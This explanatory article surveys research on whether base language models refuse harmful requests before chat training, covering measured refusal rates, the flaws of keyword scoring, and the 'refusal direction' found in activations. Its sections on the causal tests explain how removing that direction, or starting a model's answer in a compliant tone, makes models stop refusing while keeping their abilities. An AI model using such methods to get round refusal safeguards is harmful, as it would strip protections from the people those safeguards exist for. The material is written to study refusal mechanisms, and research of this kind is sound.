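# Refusal in base models: whether it exists before chat training, and what studies of the refusal direction show

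## What base models are, and three things "refusal already exists" could mean

A refusal is a language model's answer declining a request, usually with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Chat models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, refuse most requests for help with crime or abuse. Developers make them by pre-training a base model, which only continues text, and then post-training it to act as an assistant. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reported that three base models already refused many harmful requests, though fewer than their chat versions did. Researchers had for some years taken it for granted that refusal came entirely from post-training. Whether refusal "already exists" before chat training depends on what the phrase means, and the evidence is stronger for some meanings than for others.

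### From next-token prediction to an assistant

In pre-training, a language model processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, the model picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this procedure marks one stretch of text as a request and another as the reply.

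The effect appears even with harmless questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. A chat model answers that the capital is Paris. The two may differ in this way even if both have learned the answer. The book also prints a real output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The prompt was the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with a governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the 2009 calendar.

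Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now example dialogues, and the model is scored only on the assistant's replies. If some of those replies decline harmful requests, the model learns to imitate them. Preference optimization comes next. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons are first used to train a separate reward model that scores answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

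The datasets for these stages have grown. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped to write, has about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs.

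The line between the two phases has also become less clear. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, divides base-model training into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts, but Lambert lists midtraining as a post-training technique. The difference matters because a "base" model whose midtraining included chat-style dialogues has already had a little of the training that base models are supposed to lack.

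To find out when a behaviour appears, researchers need checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from after each training stage, and few developers publish them. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions, uses such checkpoints for three open model families, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. OLMo 3 also has a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT.

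### Why a chat template lets researchers test a base model

A base model given a harmful question may continue the text with another question, in which case it has neither refused nor complied. A refusal rate, the share of prompts whose answers count as refusals, therefore means little unless the prompts make an answer the natural next piece of text.

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, and it ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Post-training teaches a chat model to respond to these markers. A base model may never have seen them, but it continues documents, and a conversation transcript is a kind of document. If the transcript ends just after the assistant's label, the most likely continuation is what an assistant in such a transcript would say next. The same method also works outside refusal research. *Pretrained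 Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses base models to imitate people in forum threads and chats. The prompt is the conversation so far, with no instruction, and generation starts after the next speaker's label.

How well a chat template works on a base model depends on the model and the details of the template. Kissane and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, worked with its chat version's template unchanged. Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense with its chat version's template, so they added colons and changed the label "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1 7B, an early Meta model, they used plain labels for the two speakers. They left out the opening description of a helpful and polite assistant that the chat version normally gets, because it would have given the base model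 too much of a hint.

So a test of this kind measures the base model together with its template, because the word "assistant" is already information about who is speaking. A reader of the post remarked that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". That seems right, and it means that a base model has no single refusal rate. Running both the base and the chat model with and without the template partly addresses this problem. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of when models refer to themselves as AI, does this to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the format.

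### Activations, layers and directions

Counting refusals treats the model as a closed box. The other half of the evidence comes from inside it.

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current token and the ones before it and adds the result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. One can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

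Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions, and clustered around (4, −3) for harmless requests and (7, 1) for harmful ones. The arrow from the first cluster to the second, (3, 4), is the direction along which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found their "refusal direction" in chat models in essentially this way, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

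Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. In the toy model, the cosine with the direction (3, 4) is about 0.71 for the centre of the harmful cluster and exactly 0 for the centre of the harmless one. Someone could use this number alone to make a fair guess at whether a new request was harmful or harmless.

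The picture also shows steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. Adding the direction to the harmless point (4, −3) moves it to (7, 1), the middle of the harmful cluster. Removing the direction deletes the part of an activation that lies along it, which moves (7, 1) back to (4, −3). The operations are the same for real activations, but the results are less exact.

Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare a direction found in one model with a direction found in another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones through the training stages of two Olmo models. From SFT onward the directions are practically identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Between the base model and the later stages, the cosine is 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. The paper calls the base direction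 "distinct" and also concludes that post-training stabilizes a direction that was already there. Both descriptions are fair, because a cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, while two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

That result is about a different property and shouldn't be extended to refusal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They found nearly the same direction for truthfulness in both, but very different directions for refusal.

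### Why refusal seemed to belong to fine-tuning

Kissane and colleagues quote the older assumption that "refusal is a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training", and credit the wording to Arditi and colleagues. Arditi and colleagues take the same view in an appendix to their paper, where they say that base models do not follow instructions by default and, in particular, do not refuse harmful ones.

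This belief was reasonable. Refusing is a response to a request, and a model that continues a question with more questions isn't responding to one. Ouyang and colleagues had made the general point in 2022, when they contrasted predicting the next token of a web page with following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a simple example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue. Web pages also rarely contain a dangerous question followed by a refusal to answer it.

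Developers also treated refusal as something they still had to add. OpenAI warned in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that training a model to follow instructions could make it easier to misuse. The remedy was to make models refuse certain instructions, and OpenAI called doing so reliably "an important open research problem".

But in the same announcement, OpenAI suggested that its fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Lambert calls this the elicitation theory of post-training, but thinks it probably holds only for lighter recipes, now that leading developers spend far more on reinforcement learning. If post-training mostly brings out what the base model already has, there is no obvious reason refusal should be an exception. People turn down requests in novels, interviews and customer-service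 transcripts, so a model trained on such text could learn what refusals look like and when they are likely. This is a reason to check base models for refusal, but it doesn't show whether any particular one refuses.

Part of the apparent conflict also comes from the prompts. Arditi and colleagues gave base models the bare instruction followed by a line break, with no template. Kissane and colleagues put the request into a transcript. The same model can easily ramble in the first setting and refuse in the second.

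### Three claims

"Refusal already exists in the base model" can stand for any of three claims.

The behavioural claim is that the base model writes refusals. The test is to give it harmful requests in a suitable template and count the refusals. The representational claim is that the base model's activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along the chat model's refusal direction. The test is to check whether their cosine similarity with that direction differs between the two kinds of request. The causal claim is that this direction produces the base model's refusals, and testing it requires steering.

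These claims imply different roles for chat training. If only the representational claim holds, chat training connects an existing distinction to a new behaviour. If the causal claim holds as well, chat training strengthens a mechanism that already works.

Suppose a base model receives two requests, one for help opening the user's own jammed front door and one for help breaking into a neighbour's house, and replies to both that it does not know how. It has written refusals, so the behavioural claim holds, at least on a simple count, but its activations along the chat model's refusal direction may be the same for both requests. Kissane and colleagues call such answers "incompetent refusals" and often got them from LLaMA 1 7B when they steered it with a direction computed from its own activations.

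Now suppose that the activations do differ, but the model describes the burglary anyway. The representational claim then holds, but the causal claim fails because there is no refusal for the direction to cause. Text about burglary is more likely to go on to mention victims and police than text about jammed doors, so separating the two would help even a model that only predicts text. Arditi and colleagues reported roughly this pattern. In four base models, activations had a high cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful instructions and a low one on harmless instructions. They concluded that fine-tuning "repurposed" an existing representation for refusal. Their measurement supports the claim that the representation exists before fine-tuning, but it does not show how fine-tuning made use of it.

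In a final variant, the model distinguishes the two requests and refuses to help with the burglary, but it keeps refusing after researchers remove the direction. The first two claims are then true, and the refusals must come from something other than the direction, or from several sources at once. LLaMA 1 7B may be such a case, because it refuses harmful requests and kept refusing after researchers removed the refusal direction.

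Steering a model by adding a direction can show that the direction is enough to cause refusals, but not that the model relies on it without intervention. Removing the direction tests that reliance, but only if the model already refuses some prompts. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) ran the removal test on successive OLMo checkpoints with 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction changed almost nothing, whereas the SFT checkpoint refused nearly every prompt and had a direction that affected its refusals. For that base model, the behavioural claim is weak. The causal claim was barely tested, because a refusal rate near zero can hardly fall.

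## How often base models refuse

Some base models refuse more often than that OLMo checkpoint. Published refusal rates range from nearly zero to 97.5%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in the prompts and scoring.

### The first counts

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

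These base models refused harmful requests about sixteen times as often as harmless ones, so something about the harmful requests triggered the refusals. If the models had opened their answers with "I'm sorry" at random, they would have refused both kinds of request equally often.

The three models refused in different ways. Many refusals from Qwen and Gemma read much like those of a chat model. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, but usually in a short, blunt statement, while its chat version, Vicuna 7B v1.1, gave long, moralizing explanations. One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, so the model had little chance to learn a chatbot's style from them. But LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Kissane and colleagues say that this weakness could explain the difference instead.

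After a reader suggested trying a model with better-documented training data, one of the authors ran the same kind of test on Pythia 12B. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the model refused 13% of harmful requests, and much of its other output was nonsense.

They were not the first to find refusals in base models, as they acknowledged in a note added to the post. A few months earlier, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had tested the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama 2's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's to be harmful, which leaves about 31% and 15% that were not. According to the note, which cites correspondence with an author of the earlier paper, the base models were refusing some of these requests. But 31% and 15% are not refusal rates, because an answer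 can also be harmless if it is vague, muddled or off topic.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether base models continue a refusal that has been started for them. When the answer began with "I apologize", the share of harmful answers fell to about 14% for both Llama 2 and Gemma. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma. Their explanation is that text that starts to decline something usually goes on declining it, and a model can learn this pattern from ordinary writing. So these base models could already finish a refusal, but mostly didn't start one on their own.

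Llama 3.1 8B, a later and more capable model, refused less often than the 2024 average. Du and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, another public set, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The base model refused 21% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. Meta's chat version refused 98% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 data refused 99% and 1%, respectively. Imitating example dialogues was therefore enough to make the model refuse nearly all harmful prompts, without preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

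### Base models from 2025 and 2026

The newest counts on plain requests come from an appendix to *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), which tested the base and chat versions of three models on 200 harmful requests from a set called GuidedBench. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B refused 195 as a base model and all 200 as a chat model. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B refused 59 as a base model and 171 as a chat model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 95 this time.

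| Base model | Base version refused | Chat version refused | Harmful requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | 90% | 100 from JailbreakBench | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 98% | 100 from AdvBench | Du and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 96% | 200 from GuidedBench | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Ministral 3 8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 200 from GuidedBench | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
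| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% | 200 from GuidedBench | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |

In the table's most striking result, the Qwen3.5 base model refused 97.5% of the prompts. Chat training could add only five more refusals, so the pattern of base models refusing less often than chat models barely holds for Qwen3.5. The paper suggests that developers may now build safety into pre-training by filtering the data or adding examples written for that purpose. If so, the 97.5% reflects Alibaba's choice of training data more than what a model learns from ordinary text.

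*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for more base models, though it measured something different. Orgad, Wei and colleagues studied which weights a model needs to write harmful answers. They began each answer for the model in a compliant tone, so the model had to change course to refuse. Their detector also counted cautionary language, such as a warning that the request was illegal, even if the model went on to help.

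Under those conditions, the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused or gave a warning in 19% of cases, Mistral 7B in 23%, Qwen2.5 14B in 48% and Qwen2.5 32B in 40%. Starting the answer should make refusals rarer, and counting warnings should make them look more common, so these rates don't belong in the table above, but they are still useful for comparing models within the study. The two Qwen base models refused or gave warnings much more often than the others, and the larger did so no more often than the smaller.

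The same study measured OLMo 3 7B at each stage of its training. The rate was 33% after the main part of pre-training, 45% after midtraining and 50% after the extension to longer texts. It was 46% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose much further, to 79%, after preference optimization. So in OLMo 3, these refusals and warnings were becoming more common before chat training began. This does not fit easily with *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, where an OLMo base checkpoint rarely refused and the version after supervised fine-tuning refused nearly everything. That test used plain requests without a compliant opening, and this difference in method could explain much of the disagreement.

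### What keyword matching counts and misses

Most of these rates depend on a program that looks for set phrases. Du and colleagues printed their list, which includes apologies ("I'm sorry", "I apologize"), descriptions of the speaker ("As an AI", "As a language model", "As an assistant"), and statements that the speaker cannot or will not do something ("I cannot", "I am unable to", "I will not"). It also has two very short entries, "I am not" and "I don't". If an answer opens with one of these phrases, the program records a refusal and ignores the rest of the answer.

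Checking for a short list of phrases is a reasonable shortcut for detecting refusals in chat models. It catches most cases because, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) points out, developers usually fine-tune these models to refuse in certain fixed phrases. But the wording still varies a lot between chat models, even within the same family. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds an apology or an expression of regret in 14% of refusals from Qwen3-8B and 61% from Qwen3-32B, so a list made up mainly of apologies would do much worse on the smaller model.

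A base model hasn't been trained to use the stock phrases. It may decline the way people do, and someone asked to help with a break-in might say "No", "That's illegal" or "Are you out of your mind?", none of which is on the list. The program also checks only the opening words, so it would miss a refusal that comes after the model repeats the request. Kissane and colleagues expected their score to miss some refusals for such reasons, particularly from base models, and they read through answers by hand as a check.

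Phrase matching can also count an answer as a refusal when it isn't one. "I'm sorry to hear that" may introduce a sympathetic and complete answer, and "I don't see why not" signals agreement. Qi and colleagues' experiment with forced refusal openings gives a rough idea of the size of this error. When they made the base models begin with "I apologize", about one answer in seven was still harmful, and a phrase matcher would have scored all of those harmful answers as refusals. With "I am unable", the harmful share was 8.1% for Llama 2 and 3.9% for Gemma. The error could be smaller for openings that a model generates on its own, but it is unlikely to be zero.

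A base model with a 21% refusal rate has not necessarily complied in the other 79% of cases. A chat model that doesn't refuse has usually complied, but a base model may have done neither. Orgad and colleagues found a similar problem in a separate test on chat models from which they had removed some weights. One measure treated every answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, so it counted broken and off-topic text as harmful help. They based their conclusions on a different score.

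Missed refusals make the measured rate too low, while helpful answers counted as refusals because they open politely make it too high. To know which effect is larger for a given model, someone has to read the answers or have another model sort them into refusals, claims of inability, harmful answers and irrelevant text. GPT-4's verdicts in the Qi study aren't enough for this, because they only separate harmful answers from all others.

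### Incompetent refusals

Incompetent refusals, in which the model claims ignorance or inability instead of objecting, are hard to score with any method. The keyword list includes "I don't", so "I don't know how to do that" counts as a refusal just as "I will not help you hurt someone" does.

Kissane and colleagues saw many such answers from Pythia 12B under one prompt and from the steered LLaMA 1 7B. They also mention earlier work by Tomani and colleagues, which measured how often base models give safe answers but didn't show that the models were refusing rather than failing to produce anything useful. The distinction matters for the argument about chat training. If base models refuse because a request is harmful, chat training could strengthen that tendency. But it would have to link refusal to harm if the models are only reproducing the many apologies online from people who can't help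 with a question.

The low refusal rates on harmless requests are evidence against the second explanation, but weaker evidence than they seem, because Alpaca's instructions are mostly easy. Harmful requests often ask for specialist knowledge, so a small model that answers "I don't know" to hard questions would refuse more of them even if it didn't recognize any harm. A better control would use difficult but harmless questions, such as how to manufacture a particular industrial dye. If the model refused those as often as questions about making explosives, its refusals would have little to do with harm.

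Even then, some answers would stay ambiguous. People often turn down an awkward request by saying they wouldn't know how, when they mean they would rather not. A model trained on their writing may have learned to refuse the same way. Researchers can't tell from the wording alone whether a base model is refusing or doesn't know how to do the task, which is one reason they went on to look at its activations.

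### How much the prompt matters

The author repeated the Pythia test with the opening text that Vicuna uses, which describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%, although the opening contains no instruction to refuse and, if anything, asks the assistant to help.

This 87-point change is more than twice the 42-point gap between base and chat models in the original study, even though Pythia's weights were unchanged. Many of the new refusals were incompetent ones, and the author gave no refusal rate for harmless requests under this prompt, so Pythia may have begun to refuse everything. A 100% refusal rate on harmful requests is weak evidence until someone checks that the rate on harmless requests stays low.

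Greedy decoding probably makes such jumps larger. Suppose a base model gives a 40% probability to an answer that opens with "Sorry" and 45% to one that opens with "First" on each of 100 requests. Greedy decoding produces "First" every time, so the refusal rate is 0%. If a new prompt moves six points of probability from "First" to "Sorry", greedy decoding produces "Sorry" every time, and the rate becomes 100%. With answers sampled according to their probabilities, the rate would rise only from about 40% to about 46%. Real requests differ, so real rates don't usually flip all at once. Still, a large change in a greedy refusal rate may come from a modest change in the model's predictions, and a rate of zero does not mean that the model gives refusal a low probability.

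Some of the difference between the refusal rates of LLaMA 1 and Vicuna could come from the prompt rather than the training. Vicuna's prompt normally describes a polite assistant, and LLaMA 1 was tested without that description. Testing Vicuna without it too would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

Researchers also have to choose a prompt template, and they tend to choose one that produces coherent answers. Du and colleagues wrote that they built the base-model templates to get the best output. This is sensible, because nonsense output would not show whether a model refuses. But the template that gives the best answers is probably also the one that makes a base model behave most like a chat assistant, which may make it refuse more often. Such a template is still the right choice for studying what chat training adds.

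### How much weight a rate can bear

Suppose that the prompt and the scoring were beyond dispute. A rate based on 100 requests would still be uncertain, because another 100 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different count. For a rate p measured on n requests, the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 of 100 requests, which gives a standard error of √(0.21 × 0.79 / 100), or about 0.041. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, here about 8 points either way, so the range is about 13% to 29%. If Pythia's 13% also comes from 100 requests, its margin is between 6 and 7 points. The two ranges overlap, so the figures don't establish that Llama refuses more often than Pythia.

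The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 of 100 harmful requests and 1 of 100 harmless ones. The margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the base model's 21% and the chat version's 98% is even larger.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of requests in one study and 47.5% in another, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. The margin of error puts the first rate between about 13% and 29%, and the second, which is based on 200 requests, between about 41% and 54%. The studies used different sets of requests, which may account for some of the gap, as may any differences in template or scoring. The chat version's rate hardly changed, from 98% in the first study to 96% in the second. Chat training apparently made refusal both more common and much less dependent on the details of the test.

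The exact rates for base models are therefore unreliable, and a ranking based on rates from different studies would be almost meaningless. The general pattern is more reliable. In a conversation format, several base models from different developers decline harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, and their chat versions decline even more often. This supports the claim that those models refuse before chat training, though there is some doubt about how many of the refusals are objections and how many are statements that the model doesn't know the answer. Llama 3.1 8B is the only base model with two independent counts on plain requests, and these support a refusal rate somewhere between an eighth and a half, depending on the study and how it posed the requests.

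## The refusal direction in chat models

Researchers learned what signs of refusal to look for in activations by studying chat models, which refuse often and in recognizable ways. The founding study is the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. Most later work on refusal in base models uses that paper's method or a direction found with it.

### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had used supervised fine-tuning to teach their models to refuse, and others had used preference optimization, so a result that held for all 13 would not depend on one training method.

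For each model, they ran 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones through the chat template and recorded the activations. They took these at the template's closing tokens, after the end of the request. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not produced any of its answer. They then subtracted one average from the other, a method called difference-in-means:

r = (1/128) Σ x(harmful instruction) − (1/128) Σ x(harmless instruction)

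Here x is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, each sum runs over the 128 instructions of one kind, and r is the refusal direction.

Averaging is meant to cancel differences unrelated to harm. Harmful instructions may vary in length and in topic, such as malware or fraud. If the harmless instructions vary in similar ways, these differences mostly disappear in the subtraction. Anything that differs systematically between the two lists remains, whether or not it concerns harm. The harmful instructions came from test sets such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so a consistent difference in style between those collections would also end up in r.

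The vector r points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then

r = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The direction points along the first coordinate and has length 2. The second coordinate may carry a lot of information about the request, but it doesn't contribute to the direction because its average is the same in both groups.

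To score a new activation a along the direction, one computes how far it reaches that way:

score = (a · r) / |r|

The average harmful request scores 3 and the average harmless one scores 1. A new activation at (1.5, 4) scores (1.5 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 1.5, which is closer to the harmless average. Adding r moves it to (3.5, 4), which raises its score to 3.5, slightly above the harmful average, and leaves its second coordinate unchanged. Ideally, steering a real model has the same effect, so that the request keeps its topic and wording but the model processes it as it would a harmful one.

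This score is different from the cosine similarity that many studies report. After the addition, the activation's cosine with r is 3.5 / √(3.5² + 4²), or about 0.66. The average harmless request has a higher cosine, 0.71, despite its much lower score. For a given score along r, the cosine falls as the activation gets larger in other directions. An activation can therefore have a low cosine even if it has moved far along the refusal direction.

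### The two causal tests

Arditi and colleagues changed the model's activations and observed its answers. This showed that later parts of the model use the trace that harmful requests leave in the activations.

In the first test, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models normally answered nearly all of these, but they refused far more often with the direction added. In the paper's example, Google's Gemma 7B refuses to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. The request was unchanged, so the refusal must have come from the shift in activations.

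The second test asked whether the models depend on the direction when they refuse without any steering. The researchers deleted the part of every activation in each model that lay along the direction, then gave the model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. Refusals fell sharply in all 13 models, as expected if they depend on the direction. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%.

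That drop was measured with a phrase-matching score like those described earlier, which would also fall if the model started to produce nonsense. The researchers therefore ran the answers through a separate safety classifier, which classified many as harmful. They also gave the models standard tests of ability, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Scores barely changed. For Llama 3 70B, the difference was less than a point on both tests, and for all but two of the models, every difference was small enough to be due to chance.

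These ability scores matter because any sufficiently damaging change to a model would stop it from refusing, just as it would stop it from doing arithmetic. If the model can still do arithmetic but no longer refuses, the direction has a fairly specific connection to refusal. One test, TruthfulQA, did show a consistent decline. It checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and Arditi and colleagues pointed out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics chat models refuse to discuss.

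### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

The tests are often summarized as showing that the direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal. "Sufficient" means that adding it makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, and "necessary" means that removing it makes the model seldom refuse requests it would otherwise decline. Both terms are looser here than in logic, because Llama 3 8B still refused one harmful request in a hundred without the direction, and both findings apply to particular models and sets of prompts.

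Sufficiency also shows only that the direction can cause refusal. The researchers shifted the activations for every token by the same amount, which no ordinary request does, so the resulting refusals could arise somewhat differently from natural ones. The removal test partly addresses this problem because it starts with refusals that the model produces without intervention.

Even together, the two tests don't show that the direction is the whole mechanism. The wire between a smoke detector and its bell would pass both tests, since cutting it keeps the bell silent in a fire and putting a current through it rings the bell without smoke. But the wire neither detects smoke nor makes a sound, so understanding the alarm would still require examining the parts at each end.

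*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) divides refusal into two stages, in which earlier parts of the model build the refusal vector and later parts carry its effect to the output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied the later stage in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They steered each model, then reset most of its internal connections to their unsteered values. Keeping the steered values in only about a tenth of the connections preserved 85% of the effect on the model's choice of words. Keeping them only in the other nine tenths had almost no effect.

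Cheng and colleagues also looked at attention, the part of each layer that selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. When they froze the selection at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness. So the direction mostly changes what information attention copies and has little effect on which tokens it selects.

Their comparison of different steering vectors is more relevant to base models. In Gemma and Llama, they trained two more vectors to change refusal, instead of computing them by subtracting averages. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, or angles of roughly 84 to 65 degrees. Yet the vectors worked through nearly the same connections, and the set of connections found for one vector also carried the effect of the others. Random sets of connections twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

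Several quite different vectors can therefore each be sufficient for refusal in one model, so a direction that passes the addition test may not be the only one that does. For the same reason, a low cosine between two refusal directions is weak evidence that they do different things. This caution applies to Du and colleagues' finding that the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B have very different refusal directions. The two cases aren't exactly parallel, because Cheng and colleagues compared vectors within one model, where the later connections were the same for all of them.

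Removing the direction also appears to leave the model's understanding of right and wrong intact. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing it from the chat version of OLMo 3 7B lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero. The model's score on judging whether actions were right or wrong stayed about the same, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. The starting refusal rate was low for a chat model, so the drop is smaller than in Llama 3 8B, but the moral judgment score is a useful addition to the arithmetic and general-knowledge scores.

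### The authors' own limits

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for models they hadn't tested, particularly larger ones and the closed models of leading developers. They also said that their method for extracting the direction relied on rules of thumb and probably wasn't the best available. They saw the paper mainly as an existence proof, showing that such a direction could be found.

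They also left open what concept the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing it, but the underlying concept could be harm, danger, or something with no simple name. They couldn't tell which from their data, because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. A vector that separates harmful from harmless requests will therefore also separate refused from answered ones.

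In *COSMIC* (2025), Siu, Crispino and colleagues partly separated harmfulness from refusal by instructing chat models to refuse everything, then computing the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests as before. Because the models now refused both groups, the difference should have had little to do with whether a model was going to refuse. They then removed the instruction and added the resulting direction on harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least 95% of them, whereas Qwen2.5 72B refused 1%.

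For Llama 3.1 8B, this suggests that a signal about harm is enough to set off a refusal. But even when instructed to refuse everything, the model may still have represented the harmful requests differently, as ones it would have refused anyway. The Qwen result shows that the same explanation may not hold for every chat model. Researchers are now studying whether harm and refusal have separate directions, and how many refusal directions there are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes several directions with a large shared component.

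### Newer chat models

The models in the original study date from 2023 and 2024, but the main result has held up well in ordinary chat models released since. Cheng and colleagues could steer all three of their models both towards refusal and away from it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, repeated both tests as a preliminary check on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Adding the direction increased refusals, and removing it reduced them. That study computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for answered prompts from the average for refused ones, so the effect doesn't depend on sorting prompts by harm in advance.

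How strongly a model responds is less predictable. Siu and colleagues tested chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 512 harmless prompts. In one version of the test, they set every activation's score to that of the average harmful request, which in the two-dimensional example means setting the first coordinate to 3. Llama 3.1 8B then refused 98% of the harmless prompts, but the 70B model refused only 30%. Qwen2.5 7B refused 95% and the 72B model 63%. Gemma 2 9B refused 98% and the 27B model 76%.

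In all three families, the larger model was harder to push into refusing. Siu and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models may represent refusal differently. A simpler possibility is that larger models have more ways to recognize that a request is harmless, so pushing along one direction is less likely to override them all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the direction is sufficient for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B but not in the 70B version.

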